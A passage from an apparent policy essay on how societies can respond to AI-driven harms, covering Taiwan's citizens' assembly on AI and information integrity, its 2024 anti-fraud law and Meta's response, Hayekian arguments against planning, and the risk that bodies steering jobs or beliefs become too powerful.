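*“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited participants by sending text messages to 200,000 random numbers. It received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%, and chose people from these to match the population by gender, age and region. The 447 people who attended were divided into 44 groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital jobs. The assembly was still atypical in other ways. About 88% of participants had a college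 education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce.

Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it in their groups and put questions to experts. The assembly mostly documented an existing consensus, since most participants had wanted strong rules before they started. Discussion made them slightly more cautious. Support for large fines on platforms that damaged the integrity of information by misusing AI fell by 4.4 percentage points to 85.5%, and support for suspending offending AI systems fell by 6.9 points to 83.5%.

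The ministry linked the results to the cabinet's recently proposed anti-fraud bill, which Taiwan enacted in July 2024. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* lists the law's main duties for platforms: removing fraudulent advertisements by a deadline, verifying advertisers' identities and publishing yearly reports. Taiwan had already required identity checks for financial advertisements in 2023, before the assembly met.

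The law changed Meta's incentives. Reuters found that Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. They calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply.

The 94% figure comes from the ministry, which attributed it to stricter regulation as a whole. The ministry also mentioned its own AI scanner, a portal where citizens report scams, and partnerships with companies. Meta's internal tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that identity checks alone immediately reduced scam advertisements by at most 29%. Both figures could be right because they cover different advertisements, periods and measures.

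Audrey Tang, the digital minister when the assembly met, has called the problem of deepfake impersonation scams within Taiwan close to solved, though scammers are still trying. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026), Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. Meta's documents show that its software sent advertisements blocked in Taiwan to users in other countries instead. Counting only the harm in Taiwan therefore exaggerates how much the law prevented.

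Fraud is an easier problem than most aggregate harms because nearly everyone wants less of it and scammers have no good claim to compensation. An assembly on replacing insurance clerks with AI would have to choose between the interests of the clerks and those of customers who want lower premiums.

### Whether societies adapt without a plan

Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek would doubt that any of this planning is necessary. Hayek argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, who adjust to change better by responding to their own circumstances. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that societies adapted to the printing press and the internet over time. On a much smaller scale, the employers on Freelancer.com began relying on reputation scores within months without a regulator telling them to.

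*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will probably spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. That would give institutions more time to respond, but the paper still recommends that governments invest in making society more resilient.

Adaptation has often included planning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful. It distinguishes measures that make a harmful use less likely, measures that reduce the harm it does, and measures that repair the damage. For the agency flooded with comments, these could be a cap on comments, better sorting software, and a second consultation for groups whose comments nobody read.

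Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply to the Hayekian argument that institutions may have years rather than decades to adjust this time. Suppose the share of groups with a writing assistant doubles every year and a new law takes three years to come into effect. To keep officials reading at least eight comments from each group, the law has to take effect before 44% of groups have the assistant, so Parliament must start when only about 6% have it. At that point officials would be reading an average of 9.7 comments per group instead of 10, and hardly anyone would be asking for a law.

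They also argue that AI could weaken the institutions that would have to adapt. If automation enriches a few companies and shrinks unions, the people who most need a tax on automation will have less power to obtain it. This is more a concern than an established fact. The courts and agencies that have received more submissions have mostly coped so far. The Hayekian argument seems strongest where people can easily try something else, as employers did, and weakest for power, because people who have lost it can't use it to get it back.

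### The power to steer

A body that could steer jobs or beliefs might itself become too powerful. A ministry responsible for keeping beliefs varied could decide that criticism of the ministry was too common and try to reduce it. Even an agency that used AI to sort comments would give whoever set up the software some influence over who gets heard. Participants in Taiwan's assembly similarly asked how the government could judge AI-generated content fairly without suppressing free speech.

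The danger depends on how much discretion a rule gives officials. A cap of 10 comments applies to everyone, and the agency can enforce it without reading the comments. A tax at a published rate lets the insurer decide whether to lay off each clerk. If the insurer needed a permit for every layoff, the official who issued permits could demand something in return.

A government can influence the conditions in which people form beliefs without trying to control what they believe. It can buy a variety of models for its own offices and pay independent researchers to publish how similar the leading models' answers are. Under this approach, no official would have the authority to intervene if the public's opinions became less varied. That leaves a gap in the table, but giving an official that authority would probably be worse.

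The objection is harder to answer for power, because the government is one of the parties that need limits. Dividing the work among several bodies would help. A statistical office could publish the cost of a general strike, courts could review how ministries use AI, and an assembly chosen by lot could recommend limits. Truong and colleagues hold that people should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions for as long as people bear the consequences. Ministers have a reason to accept such arrangements while they depend on voters and on workers' taxes, but they would have less reason once AI supplied most of the revenue.
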